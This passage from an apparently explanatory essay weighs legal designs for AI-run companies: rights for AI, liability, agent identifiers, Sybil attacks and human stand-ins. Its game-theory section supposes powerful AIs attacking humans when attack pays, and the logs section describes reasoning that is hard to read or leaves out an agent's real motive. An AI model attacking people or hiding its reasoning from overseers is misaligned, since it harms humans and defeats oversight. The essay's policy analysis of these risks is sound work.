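As Markovic notes in discussing Hoel and Aguirre's paper, Salib and Goldstein, two of the three people who proposed the A-corp, have also made the more ambitious argument that giving AIs some rights could make humans safer. They have in mind the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, which companies already have.

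They start from a conflict between humans and powerful AIs whose goals differ. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of 3.

If the two sides can trade, and years of trade are worth another 5 to each of them as long as both stay peaceful, then peace is worth 8, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But trade is worth nothing to an AI that cannot keep what it earns or enforce a contract, which is why Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the rights to do both.

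In this example, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein agree that rights are not a complete solution. An AI strong enough to win with few losses might also gain more from attacking than from trade.

Hoel and Aguirre reject the idea because they think almost any rights for AI would start a slippery slope toward a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. That prediction is hard to prove or disprove in advance. Companies have owned property for centuries without gaining the vote, but humans ran those companies. AIs that controlled a large share of the economy could press for more rights.

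*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) makes a simpler objection. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car itself should pay for a crash, but holding the car liable would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing. An A-corp partly meets this objection, since it would own assets and have a known owner. But Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on the AI keeping what it earns, and an A-corp's earnings ultimately belong to its human owners. An AI that expects its owners to take the money has less reason to value the trade.

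### Logs as evidence

A signed record shows which token authorized a payment, which manager issued the token and which A-corp backed it. Few human companies could produce so complete a record, and their employees can agree on a false account. A victim of an A-corp might therefore find it easier to prove who authorized the act than a victim of an ordinary firm would.

Proving an M-corp's intent may be difficult. Hoel and Aguirre observe that the evidence would be in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. At fifty documents an hour, one lawyer would need about ten working years to read a million. Software can search them much faster, so the volume is only a nuisance. The greater danger is that the logs may not explain the M-corp's decision. Some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to read, and even a readable explanation may leave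 out the real reason for an act.

Proving an AI agent's intent is a bigger problem for prosecutors than for most injured strangers, because a negligence claim does not require proof of intent. A log of ignored warnings would be excellent evidence of carelessness. Delaware's draft presumes that an agent meant the foreseeable results of its acts, which makes its private reasoning less important.

None of this helps if the log has disappeared. A company that expects to lose a lawsuit has a reason to delete its records, and a court cannot compel a company that no longer exists to hand them over. An independent firm should therefore hold a copy. Both sides should be able to accept that. However, it would be expensive for an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day, and it would put a lot of customers' private information in one place.

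### Identifiers for agents

Engineers have been working on thin identity separately. In *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper that Arbel and colleagues cite, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information about it, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact after an accident.

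Later proposals connect the identifier to more of the surrounding law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reasons that because nobody can jail an AI system, each of its actions has to be traceable to a legal person and ultimately to humans. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) covers people, companies and machines in one scheme, and leaves legal responsibility with the people and companies. If nobody can fix an agent's behavior in advance, the scheme requires, besides identification, live control over the agent or a live means of recovery before it may act. This requirement is close to what Hoel and Aguirre want from their responsible human.

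Blockchain developers have also written standards for registering agents, including ERC-8004. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that no current standard stops one operator from registering many agents that appear to be independent. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. A face scan can show that two accounts belong to one person, but it can't be used on AI agents, which also cost almost nothing to copy.

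*Toward Web 4.0* suggests three things an identity might be tied to: a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator, or collateral that the operator deposits. A fingerprint cannot separate businesses that use the same model. A statement is reliable only if the operator is honest. Collateral looks the most useful, because an operator who wants a thousand identities has to pay a thousand deposits, and each deposit can go to a victim. Collateral is in effect a capital requirement, so the earlier arithmetic applies to it too.

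### People who pose as the accountable human

Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The A-corp has the same weakness, since its public record could name an owner who is standing in for someone else.

The cost per company of hiring a stand-in depends on how many companies the law lets him serve. If he charges $10,000 a year and fronts for a thousand companies, he adds $10 to the annual cost of each. If he may serve only five, he adds $2,000, which is more than enough to discourage splitting in the middle row of the table above. He would probably also charge more if he risked prison for what the companies did. A limit on the number of companies per person would need exceptions for large corporate groups with honest reasons for having many subsidiaries, and those exceptions would be very useful to anyone trying to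 evade the rule.

Prosecutors can threaten a stand-in with prison, and he may then reveal who hired him. But if he is poor, he still cannot pay a victim.

Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one country could go in restricting companies formed in another. Their proposal to cut M-corps off from banks relies on the Financial Action Task Force, the body that sets international standards against money laundering. Such standards are not always followed. In the *Global Shell Games* experiment, many firms that form companies ignored the international rules on identifying customers. Banks may comply more often, since regulators inspect them and can fine them heavily. But an M-corp that deals only in cryptocurrency might never need a bank.
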